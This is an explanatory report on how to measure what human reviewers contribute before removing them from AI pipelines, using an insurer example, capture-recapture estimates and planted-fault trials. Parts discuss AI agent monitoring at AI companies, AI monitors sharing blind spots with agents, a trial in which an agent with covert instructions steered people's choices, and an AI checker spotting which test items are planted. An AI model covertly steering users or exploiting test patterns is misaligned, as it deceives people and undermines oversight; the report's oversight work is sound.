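# Detecting delayed failures after human review is removed from AI pipelines

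## What human reviewers catch and why errors can surface months later

Organisations that let AI systems write code or decide insurance claims have usually kept a review layer, a step at which people check the system's output before it takes effect. A programmer reads a proposed change before it joins the product, and an examiner looks over a decision before the insurer pays or refuses. The practice is much older than AI. In software it goes back at least to 1976, when Fagan made code inspection a formal procedure, as Monperrus recounts in *The End of Code Review*.

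Human review takes money and time, and AI systems now produce work faster than people can read it. In *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Monperrus goes further, arguing that coding agents, AI systems that write, test and repair software on their own, have made human review unnecessary for code quality.

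Some AI pipelines may well not need human reviewers. To find out whether a particular one does, an organisation has to know how many faults only its reviewers would stop. A check's catch rate is the share of faulty items it stops, but a high catch rate can mislead, because a later check might have stopped many of the same faults. A marginal catch is a fault that one check stops and no later check would have stopped. If that check is removed, each of its marginal catches becomes an escape, which is a fault that passes every check and takes effect. Some escapes do visible damage the same day, but others go unnoticed for months, so a quarter without visible problems is only weak evidence that the reviewers weren't needed.

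### Removed, replaced or kept in name only

When an organisation removes a review layer entirely, output takes effect without anyone reading it, and every fault the reviewers used to stop reaches whatever checks come later. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, works partly this way. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, says that most of its own low-risk changes ship without human review (Kerner, 2026). Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review have their work sent to a human reviewer until their record improves.

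An AI reviewer that replaces human reviewers needs to stop the same faults they did. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they merge, and a retrospective check by the company found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This is a good reason to add an AI reviewer but a poor one to remove the human reviewers, because the sample contains only bugs that had already passed the checks of the time. Bugs that human reviewers stopped never became incidents, so the result doesn't show whether Claude would have stopped them too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) also raises the concern that AI monitors share blind spots with the AI agents they oversee.

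A layer can also remain in place after losing some or all of its effect, which makes it an eroded safeguard. People still press the approve button but, as Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) put it in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, they lack the time, evidence or authority to scrutinise what they approve. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people working with an AI agent chose the option it had covert instructions to favour, even though they formally made every decision themselves.

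Erosion of human review makes it harder to measure the effect of removing it. If an organisation drops review and its results don't change, the AI system may be good enough, or the reviewers may have stopped reading a year earlier, leaving little review to remove. The approval records look the same in both cases.

### How far removal has gone in 2026

The change is easiest to see in software. On 1 September 2026 GitHub, the largest host of shared code, gave its AI assistant Copilot the power to approve pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting permission to merge. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is in public preview and off by default. Unless an administrator turns it on, Copilot's reviews do not count toward the approvals a change needs. Once it is on, Copilot's approval counts like a colleague's and also lapses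 if the programmer then adds new code. Administrators can restrict the feature to chosen file paths, for example by letting Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to the payment system. With the feature on, a repository that requires one approval can accept a change that no second person has read. GitHub published no figures on uptake with the announcement. Meta has also automated some of its code approvals.

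Survey evidence of middling quality suggests that most software teams have not removed human review. Kerner describes a poll by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated review and so benefits if human reviewers appear overwhelmed. In the poll, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. While 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. These figures are compatible because an agent can review a change before a person does. An earlier LeadDev report found that 57% of organisations require people to review all AI-generated code.

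It is less clear how thorough that review is. In the same poll, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the damage from a bad change could spread. These answers are self-reported and may be flattering or exaggerated. If they are roughly accurate, though, the erosion of human review is currently a more common problem in software than its removal.

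The most extreme numbers come from the companies that build the AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the safety research group Apollo Research, collected what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about how they monitor AI agents internally. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions were escalated for further review. At Anthropic, automated monitors on the most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, and people read at most about one in a million.

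The figures cover only safety review, which is a search for agents that misbehave. Anthropic says its engineers still direct and review the code Claude writes in their ordinary work. The figures show that human safety review at this scale depends almost completely on the automated monitors that choose what people see. If a monitor passes over a transcript, a person will almost certainly never see it.

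### Entry, trigger and recognition

A failure involves at least three events, which can be far apart in time: a fault enters the system, conditions arise that make it do damage, and someone recognises what has gone wrong. The fault is latent until it first causes visible harm. The discovery lag is the time between the fault taking effect and someone recognising it.

All three moments are unusually clear in the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, because Microsoft published a preliminary report within days. Millions of accounts lost Outlook email, Teams and other services for about 24 hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) both report Microsoft's statement that the outage did not stem from AI or AI agents. A missing human review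 was not among the causes Microsoft named either, so the case serves here only as an example of delay.

In July, Microsoft updated its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic on to services such as email, to fix an earlier problem. The update contained a defect that could make processes inside a server compete for the same locked resource until the server stalled. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) explains that Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect is worse on machines with more. Engineers then released the update gradually over several weeks, watching for trouble, and saw none. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update ran worldwide for more than three months without affecting users.

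Several fairly ordinary events coincided to trigger the outage. The day before, an unrelated problem took nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, which did no harm by itself. About 15 hours before the main failure, Teams had problems and switched its traffic, as designed, to the gateway that also carries email. The busiest hours of the American working day followed. Under the combined load, some servers hit the July defect and stopped responding. The traffic system moved their users to healthy servers, which then hit the same defect, and in under two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

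At about 11.20 a.m. US Eastern time, engineers received an alert that email was failing. They needed three more hours to establish that users were not sending unusual amounts of traffic, and that the load on the remaining servers had come from the loss of the others. Microsoft at first publicly attributed the failure to a recent server upgrade and only later identified the July defect. The defect's age also slowed the repair. Microsoft's usual way of undoing a bad change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

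Microsoft appears to have released the update gradually, which is a sound precaution. No problems were recorded in August, September and October because high load and reduced capacity had not yet coincided on the affected machines. The update was harmless under the conditions of those three months, but it was already flawed, so the clean record was not proof that it was sound.

Nearly all of Microsoft's discovery lag fell between the defect's entry and its trigger. Once the defect began to do damage, Outlook users noticed within hours. Wrong decisions about individual people tend to go unrecognized for longer after the harm begins. If an AI system wrongly refuses an insurance claim, the harm begins immediately, without any trigger, but the claimant may not appeal, or may appeal months later, and the insurer may treat the first few appeals as isolated complaints. If the system wrongly pays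 a claim, the claimant is best placed to notice but has good reason to keep quiet. Most of the lag in such a pipeline therefore falls between harm and recognition, with no outage to reveal the error.

### How removal hides its own effects

Kasneci and Kasneci observe that some failures add errors and also weaken the human and institutional checks that would have caught them. Removing a review layer is a clear example. Reviewers count faults as they stop them, so when they leave, the organisation loses a safeguard and a way to measure how often faults occur at the same time.

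In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI system decides 100,000 claims a month, and 1% of the decisions, or 1,000, are faulty. Human reviewers catch 60% of the faults. Later checks, such as automated consistency tests and payment controls, catch half of the faults that reach them. Every fault that gets past both is a harmful escape.

| Per month | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
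| Faults that reviewers stop | 600 | 0 |
| Faults that reach the later checks | 400 | 1,000 |
| Faults that the later checks stop | 200 | 500 |
| Harmful escapes | 200 | 500 |
| Faults on record before any escape comes to light | 800 | 500 |

The reviewers stop 600 faults, but only 300 of these are marginal catches, because later checks would have stopped the other half. The 300 figure assumes that the later checks work as well on the faults reviewers used to catch as on the ones reviewers used to miss. In a real pipeline, the checks might do better or much worse on the faults reviewers used to catch, so the insurer could not rely on this assumption without evidence.

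The last two rows of the table show that removing review raises harmful escapes from 200 to 500 a month but lowers recorded faults from 800 to 500. A manager who divides recorded faults by claims will therefore see the error rate fall from 0.8% to 0.5% in the month the reviewers leave, even though the true rate has stayed at 1% and more harmful errors are reaching customers.

The number of recorded faults can also fall even when the AI system itself gets worse. If its true fault rate rises to 1.2% after the change, the later checks stop 600 of 1,200 faults. The recorded count is then well below the old 800, although real faults have risen by a fifth. The count would return to 800 only if the fault rate reached 1.6%, and by then there would be 800 harmful escapes a month, four times as many as at the start.

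Weakened human review distorts the record in the same way as removing it, but less severely. If tired reviewers catch 20% of 1,000 faults instead of 60%, they stop 200, later checks stop half of the remaining 800, and 400 escape. Escapes have doubled from 200, yet the record shows a reassuring drop in faults from 800 to 600 and a person's approval on every claim.

A careful manager who looked at each check separately would notice that the later checks now stop 500 faults a month, up from 200. This increase is worth watching, but it could be mistaken for better performance by the automated checks. Because the record includes only the faults they caught, the manager can't calculate how many escaped without already knowing that these checks catch half of what reaches them.

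Appeals, audits and complaints eventually add some escapes to the record, but only after the discovery lag. If no escape were discovered for three months, roughly as long as Microsoft's defect lay dormant, the insurer would have 1,500 harmful escapes in place, 900 more than with review. The record would look its best while managers were deciding whether the change had worked.

Everyday experience is unlikely to correct the impression. Removing review raises the rate of harmful escapes from one decision in 500 to one in 200, but a member of staff who handles a few dozen decisions a week could go a month at either rate without encountering one. Kasneci and Kasneci call the result calibration debt. People rely on a system more and more because it usually works, and its serious failures are too rare to reduce that reliance to the level the evidence supports. Meanwhile, the former reviewers lose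 practice, so rehiring them would not immediately make review as good at catching errors as it was before.

An organisation could partly make up for this by counting escapes directly, whoever discovers them and however late. Few software teams seem able to do so. In the poll that Kerner describes, 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production, while 30% said they track their AI tools' use of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. Another 24% said their organisations keep no measurements of code review.

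## Measuring what the reviewers contribute before removing them

An organisation can measure what its reviewers contribute only while they are still reviewing. Before deciding whether it can remove them, it needs a baseline record of the faults they stop, how serious those faults are and how many others they miss. An ordinary approval log contains almost none of this information.

### Building the baseline

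The insurer in the running example, whose AI system decides 100,000 claims a month, could begin by improving its log. For each claim, the log would record the AI system's original decision, the decision that took effect and the reviewer's reason for any difference.

The log also has to record whether each change was right, because reviewers can spoil good work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote programs for 116 coding problems, and AI models then reviewed and rewrote the programs without running them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed programs by Claude Opus 4.7, it repaired 3 and broke 13. A log that only counted changes would show 16 catches. When Opus 4.7 reviewed its own programs, it repaired 3 and broke 3, so the pass rate stayed at 91.4%. Human reviewers can also spoil good work, for instance by changing a correct refusal into a wrong payment.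 Objections that lead to no change need confirming too, especially if an AI tool raised them, because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that AI reviewers can over-criticise correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

The next step is to sort the confirmed faults by type and severity, since an average catch rate can hide large differences. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of the model that had written the material found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors about whether something would work in its real setting. An insurer might separate misread documents, misapplied policy terms, wrong sums and missed fraud. A person should grade the severity of each fault by the harm it would do if it took effect. In Song's experiment,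 reviewers from other model families labelled 55% of their unmatched findings major or critical, although some of those findings may have been real, unplanted defects.

So far the record contains only faults that the reviewers noticed. To find the ones they missed, the insurer gives a random sample of claims to experienced examiners, who decide each claim from its file without seeing the AI system's answer or the ordinary reviewer's. The ordinary reviewers handle the same claims as usual and shouldn't know which ones are in the sample, or they will read those more carefully.

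Blind parallel review hides the AI's answer from reviewers because people who see it first may adopt its assumptions and overlook the same problems. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) treats this as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test, but cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on AI less when they had to form their own judgement first.

When the decisions differ, a third person decides. That person should see the competing answers and the reasons for them, but not which came from the AI system. It is also worth sending them some cases on which everyone agreed, because an examiner and an AI system can make the same mistake. Some disputes will have no right answer, usually because the policy wording is ambiguous. These should be counted separately, since treating them as AI errors would exaggerate what the reviewers contribute.

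### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

The insurer's reviewers stop 600 faulty decisions a month. If they never reject a sound decision, they approve 99.4% of the decisions they review. If that rate then rises to 99.8%, they are stopping only 200 a month.

The AI system may have improved. If it now makes 333 faulty decisions a month and the reviewers still catch 60% of them, they stop 200 and pass 133 on to the later checks. But the reviewers may instead have tired and, as in the earlier example, catch only 20% of 1,000 faulty decisions. They would still stop 200 but pass on 800, six times as many. The approval rate is the same in both cases.

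Blind parallel review can separate the two cases because its measure of the AI system's fault rate doesn't depend on how hard the ordinary reviewers work. Ghanem recommends comparing reviewers' override rate with the system's measured error rate, and thinks that a reviewer who never overrules a system known to make errors isn't reviewing. If 1% of decisions are faulty and reviewers overrule 0.2%, they can't be catching more than a fifth of the faults.

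Counts of review comments have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's proposed code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced a team of AI reviewers. Anthropic's customers had complained that many changes were only skimmed. The increase suggests that shallow reading was why many changes had received no substantive comments, but a reviewer that comments too freely would also cause an increase, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting one.

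### Working out the marginal catches

To count the marginal catches, let R be the number of faults the reviewers stop, and d the share of those that the later checks would have stopped anyway. The count is then

R × (1 − d)

Removing review raises harmful escapes by exactly this number, provided the AI system and the later checks keep working as before. The table's first column repeats the earlier example, and the second changes only how well the later checks catch each group of faults.

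| Per month | Later checks equally good on all faults | Later checks best on the faults reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reviewers stop (R) | 600 | 600 |
| Share of these that later checks would stop (d) | 50% | 90% |
| Marginal catches | 300 | 60 |
| Faults that reviewers miss | 400 | 400 |
| Share of these that later checks stop | 50% | 20% |
| Harmful escapes with review | 200 | 320 |
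| Harmful escapes without review | 500 | 380 |

The reviewers catch 60% of faults in both columns, but removing them increases the harm by 150% in the first column and by less than 20% in the second. The catch rate alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to remove them.

The second pipeline is also the worse one while the reviewers stay. Its reviewers and later checks tend to catch the same kinds of faults, so the reviewers are easier to do without, but 320 faults get through every month. An insurer with this pipeline could reasonably conclude that review adds little and that 320 faults a month is unacceptable. It might then spend the money on a check that catches the other kind of fault.

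People often estimate the combined miss rate of two checks by multiplying their individual miss rates, which is right only if the misses are unrelated. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses this method for laboratory hazards and calculates that a person who misses 20% and an AI assistant that misses 30% would together miss 6%. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case. In the insurer's second pipeline, the reviewers miss 40% of faults and the later checks, working alone, would miss 38%. Multiplying gives 15.2%, or 152 escapes, but the actual number is 320.

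Ghanem gives the correction for an author and a checker, but it applies equally to two checks. The true rate of both failing is the product of their average failure rates plus their covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. Here the covariance is 0.168, so the true rate is 0.152 + 0.168 = 0.32.

The insurer can't measure d from its normal operations, because while the reviewers are at work, the later checks receive only the faults that reviewers missed. A manager in the second pipeline would see the later checks stopping 20% of the faults that reach them, apply that figure to the reviewers' 600 catches and predict 480 extra escapes, when the actual increase would be 60.

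A replay gives a better estimate of how many errors the later checks would catch without the reviewers. The insurer takes the AI system's original decisions on the 600 claims that reviewers corrected and runs them through a copy of those checks, without moving any money. If people operate one of the checks, they shouldn't know that the claims are a replay. The insurer can also plant faults to test kinds of error that rarely occur naturally.

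The insurer should count marginal catches separately for each level of severity. Sixty wrongly refused operations could easily matter more than 300 small overpayments.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

The example assumes 1,000 faulty decisions a month, but a real insurer would have to estimate the number, including the faults that every reader missed. Biologists face a similar problem when they count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes how software engineers adapted this method, called capture-recapture, by treating each inspector's findings as a catch.

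Suppose the insurer's blind sample contains 10,000 claims, a tenth of the month's total. The ordinary reviewers find A = 60 faults, the blind examiners find B = 50, and C = 30 faults appear on both lists. The examiners have thus found half of the reviewers' 60. If they are equally good at finding the faults the reviewers missed, they have found half of all the faults, and there must be 100. In symbols, with N for the total:

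C / A = B / N, so N = AB / C = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the two groups found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different faults, which leaves 20 that both missed. The reviewers caught 30 of the 50 faults the examiners found, a catch rate of 60%.

An overlap of 30 is small enough for chance to affect the estimate noticeably. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applied the method to patient records, uses an adjusted formula, (A + 1)(B + 1)/(C + 1) − 1. For the insurer, this gives about 99 faults, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84 to 115, so both groups could have missed between 4 and 35. A sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about ten faults, far too few for this estimate, so a useful baseline takes a lot of examiners' time.

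The calculation works only if both groups read the same version of each claim, the insurer matches their findings correctly, the groups search independently, and every fault is about equally easy to find. The last condition nearly always fails. Suppose there are 100 faults, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and two reviewers each find 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 50, and about 41 are on both lists. The formula gives 61 faults in total. The reviewers have found 59 between them, so only two seem to be missing, but the true number is 41. This happens even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Any fault that neither could recognise is missing from A, B and C.

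Studies of software inspection fit this. Briand and colleagues used inspections by professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and that it could seriously underestimate the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimation in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. El Emam and Laitenberger's results for teams of two are more encouraging. A version of the method that allows for differences in inspectors' ability led to better decisions than never reinspecting.

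The estimate will instead be too high if one group concentrates on medical evidence and the other on payment sums, because their lists will barely overlap. The insurer can't tell from two lists which problem it has. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease records, notes that researchers need a further source to assess dependence between two, and recommends using at least three. Later appeals and complaints about the same 10,000 claims already give the insurer a third source, though a slow one. If they soon reveal more than 20 faults that were on neither list, the estimate was too low. Until then, the insurer would do well to treat 100 as a probable minimum.

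### When AI models check AI work

Replacing one or both groups of readers with AI models costs much less, but it can make the formula badly underestimate the number of errors. Song's experiment used material with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the model that wrote the material found 56 of them, and GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 64. They had 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, which would mean that 17 escaped both reviewers, when 65 actually did. It would also put the first model's catch rate at 55%, when it was 37%.

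The exact counts warrant some caution because Song is the sole author, nobody manually checked the program that matched findings to errors, and this pair of runs had one of the higher combined totals. But the direction is what one would expect if the same errors were easy or hard for both models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own provider, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

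Programs written by different models also tend to fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from twelve models on 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72% did. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran 48 programs written by coding agents on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Both experiments tested models writing code, not reviewing it, so they are indirect evidence about review, but they make it less safe to assume that a second model will notice the first one's mistakes.

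Human readers aren't fully independent either. Ron and colleagues repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written separately by 27 people also failed together more often than independent programs would. In the repeat, many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, an unclear clause in an insurance policy could mislead the AI system, the reviewer and the blind examiner.

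Using a different model for review helps somewhat. In Song's experiment, two sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of their combined finds, compared with 37–46% for sessions of different models. One review by each of two models found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by the model that wrote the material. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model.

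Xiang and colleagues' results also count against a rule of always using another company's model as the reviewer. GPT-5.5 raised the pass rate of its own programs from 71.6% to 84.5% by reviewing them, and Opus 4.7 raised it further, to 89.7%. But GPT-5.5, the weaker reviewer, made Opus 4.7's programs worse.

Ghanem proposes measuring each pair of AI author and checker directly, by dividing the checker's miss rate on the author's own faults by its miss rate on faults from elsewhere. If a checker misses 40% of the author's faults and 20% of the others, the ratio is 2, and its catch rate on the others would badly overstate its value in this pipeline. The organisation should calculate the ratio for each type of fault and recalculate it whenever either model changes.

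The later checks need the same scrutiny if an AI model wrote them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which AI-written tests mirrored the error patterns of the model that generated them. If the same model produced the insurer's claims system and its consistency tests, the tests may be least likely to catch the faults that reviewers now catch. A fixed rule that blocks any payment above the policy limit doesn't have this problem, but it catches only those payments.

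### What review does besides catching faults

Reviewers also learn how a system works by reading its output, and Xiang and colleagues list knowledge transfer among the purposes of code review. This knowledge is already harder to keep when AI writes the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. To measure this knowledge, an organisation can count how many people have recently worked on or reviewed each part of a system. A slower but better measure is how long staff take to explain, without AI help, a past failure in a part they don't normally handle.

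People may also work more carefully when they expect review. At the insurer, these would be the staff who write the AI system's instructions and prepare the claim files. To measure the effect, the insurer could tell a randomly chosen half of its teams that examiners will review all of their claims, tell the other half that examiners will review only a few, and compare the fault rates before any correction. If less careful work raised the system's fault rate from 1% to 1.2%, removing review in the first pipeline would raise escapes to 600 instead of 500, and a count of marginal catches would leave out the extra 100.

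Finally, an approval makes someone responsible for a decision. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide to using AI in code review, still calls for approval by a code owner, the person or team in charge of that part of the code. Ghanem argues that accountability works in advance, because people choose differently when they expect to have to justify the result. To see whether it exists in practice, the insurer could pick past decisions at random and ask who was answerable for each. It could then check whether the person named agrees, had enough time and information to judge the claim, and could have stopped the payment. A drill can measure how long that person takes to halt the system. If the reviewers' signatures fail these tests, little accountability is lost by removing the reviewers, but the insurer still needs to find someone who can answer for the claims.

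## Testing the remaining checks with planted faults

Planted faults are errors that an organisation deliberately puts into its work to see whether its checks catch them. The organisation knows how many it planted and can send them to whichever check it wants to test. Natural faults are less useful for judging what would happen without reviewers, because nobody knows how many there are and, while reviewers are still working, later checks receive only the faults that reviewers missed.

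### From radar screens to Netflix

The practice began with people watching for rare events. Air-defence systems showed artificial aircraft to radar operators who might otherwise see nothing unusual for a whole shift. This kept the operators alert and let their supervisors track their performance. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg suggested testing programmers in the same way. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM turned the idea, now known as error seeding, into a way to estimate how many errors a program contains.

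NBS, the US National Bureau of Standards, explains Mills's estimate in a survey of software testing. Suppose someone plants S errors in a program, and testing then finds K of them along with I real ones. If testing is equally good at finding both kinds, it has found the same share of each, K/S, so the total number of real errors is about

E = I × S / K

Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted errors and 219 real ones. The estimated total is 219 × 100 / 73 = 300 real errors, which leaves an estimated 81 in the program. The 27 planted errors that the testers missed also have to be removed.

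This is the capture-recapture formula again, with planted errors in place of marked animals. It needs only one group of readers, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether two groups would overlook the same errors. But the planted errors must be as hard to find as real ones.

Mills also worked out how much confidence a good result deserves. If testing finds all S planted errors and no more than E real ones, the confidence that the program contained no more than E real errors is

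S / (S + E + 1)

To see why, suppose the program contained E + 1 real errors. If all the errors are equally easy to find, each of the S + E + 1 errors is equally likely to be found last. The testers will be wrongly reassured only if the last one is real, which has a probability of (E + 1) / (S + E + 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. With 99 planted errors and no real ones found, the confidence that there are none is 99%. The confidence that there are no more than ten real errors is 90% with 100 planted errors, but only 45% with nine. To give high confidence, a test therefore needs many more planted errors than the number of real ones it is meant to rule out.

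*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises a test of the method's assumptions on 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before failing. Planted and real errors both varied widely in how hard they were to find, which supports treating them as roughly alike. However, errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a real one. At the insurer, a planted overpayment could cancel a real underpayment in the same way.

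Chaos engineering tests a running system by deliberately disabling part of it to see whether the rest copes. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how the streaming company Netflix does this. A program named Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours, when engineers are around to repair whatever breaks. In a larger exercise, Chaos Kong, engineers simulate an outage of an entire region of Amazon's data centres and redirect its traffic elsewhere. By 2019, Netflix had a platform that generated and ran such experiments automatically, according to *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019).

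The 2017 article also describes a possible experiment on the service that records where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers would split a small percentage of users into two groups and make the service fail for only one. They would predict beforehand that both groups would start about the same number of videos per second. If the numbers differ, a minor service can disrupt a major one, and the engineers have found a weakness to repair.

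Video starts are a convenient measure because they drop as soon as viewers can't play a film. An insurer has no comparable measure. If it let half of its claims skip human review and compared complaints a week later, the two halves might well look the same, because most wrong decisions are discovered much later. Planting faults gives the insurer a result within days or weeks. It can disable a component and keep a comparison group, as in chaos engineering, and use errors whose right answers it already knows, as Mills did.

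### Designing the trial

The insurer first chooses which types of fault to plant. The baseline log of reviewers' corrections is the best place to start, along with successful appeals and past incidents. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists basing faults on real events as a principle of chaos engineering. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues also look to past outages, but they consider any input that could plausibly disrupt the system a good candidate. This broader choice matters for an insurer too, because its log contains only the kinds of fault that somebody has noticed.

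The mix of planted fault types can change the result considerably. Suppose half of the AI system's real faults are wrong sums and half are misapplied policy terms. Reviewers catch 90% of the wrong sums and 30% of the misapplied terms, or 60% of all faults. Wrong sums are easier to invent, so a hurried team might plant 160 of them and only 40 misapplied terms. Reviewers would then find 144 + 12 = 156 of the 200, or 78%. If they also found 600 real faults, Mills's formula would give a real total of 769 instead of 1,000. The team can avoid this error by planting the types in their real proportions, or by scoring each type separately and weighting the results afterwards.

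An examiner can write a realistic fault by taking a real claim, replacing the personal details and changing one thing. The examiner might move a date of diagnosis, swap two similar policy clauses or have the system accept a duplicate invoice. A second examiner should confirm that the resulting decision is wrong. Software teams can produce faults with much less work by using automated tools that make small changes to code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Some of these changes don't affect what the program does, so a check that doesn't catch them hasn't missed a fault. Automated faults are also less useful if they don't resemble the mistakes an AI system makes.

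The trial needs sound items as well as faulty ones, because a check that rejects everything would get a perfect score if every item were faulty. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an AI auditor on 12 pairs of software packages. One package in each pair was sound and the other had a planted defect, although all 24 had passed a formal proof check. In one defective package, an added rule skipped the incorrect code and supplied the required result. The auditor found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. An expert had reviewed the pairs before seeing the auditor's verdicts, so those verdicts couldn't influence what counted as a defect.

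Each planted fault goes into a register that only two or three people can read. An entry gives the claim number, the type and severity of the fault, the correct decision, the time of planting and the point at which the item must be stopped. Restricting access keeps the test blind, meaning that its subjects don't know which items are planted. But if planted claims all arrive at midnight or have consecutive numbers, a reviewer may notice the pattern, and an AI checker may pick it up without anyone realising.

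The insurer then spreads the planted claims among its real work. Two hundred a month is about ten per working day, or one in every 500 claims. But they increase the number of faulty decisions by a fifth, so planting many more could change how reviewers behave.

No planted fault may take effect. Cameron repeats a warning from a software engineering handbook that inserting faults "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". At the insurer, the safest place to stop a planted claim is after every check has run, just before the payment or refusal letter goes out. The program that stops it should read the claim number from the register and leave no mark that the earlier checks could detect. The insurer should first try this program on harmless items. After that, someone other than the program's author should account for every entry in the register each day and suspend planting if any is unaccounted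 for. In a software company, planted faults belong in a copy of the product that nobody can release to customers.

Because the claimants are fictitious, nobody is waiting for a decision on a planted claim. After the test, staff have to remove the planted claims from the accounts, the error statistics and any data they use to train or adjust the AI system. Otherwise the system could learn from the planted mistakes.

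When scoring the test, the insurer should record whether each planted fault was stopped and, separately, whether anyone identified it. A reviewer who sends a claim back because of a missing signature has stopped the planted overpayment without noticing it, and might not stop the next one.

The test should also record how long each fault took to detect and how many were never found. Suppose reviewers catch 120 faults after one day, payment controls catch 40 after five days, and the remaining 40 reach the final stop undetected. The average time to detection is two days, but this leaves out the fifth of the faults that were never found. It is more informative to report that the checks had found 60% of all the faults after one day and 80% after five.

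### With the reviewers and without them

To learn what removing the reviewers would do, the insurer writes 400 faults and randomly divides them into two groups of 200. The first group goes through the pipeline as usual, and the second skips the reviewers and goes straight to the later checks. Real claims still go through review, so the trial puts no customers at risk.

With the catch rates in the running example, the expected results are:

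| | Reviewers present | Reviewers absent |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 200 | 200 |
| Faults that reviewers stop | 120 | 0 |
| Faults that reach the later checks | 80 | 200 |
| Faults that the later checks stop | 40 | 100 |
| Faults missed by every check | 40 | 100 |

The reviewers find 120 of 200, or 60%. With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the result by several percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%. If the reviewers also found 600 real faults that month, Mills's formula gives

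600 × 200 / 120 = 1,000

real faults in total. The confidence interval for the catch rate puts this total between about 900 and 1,130. The range covers only the uncertainty due to chance. If the planted faults were easier to find than the real ones, the true total could be well above it.

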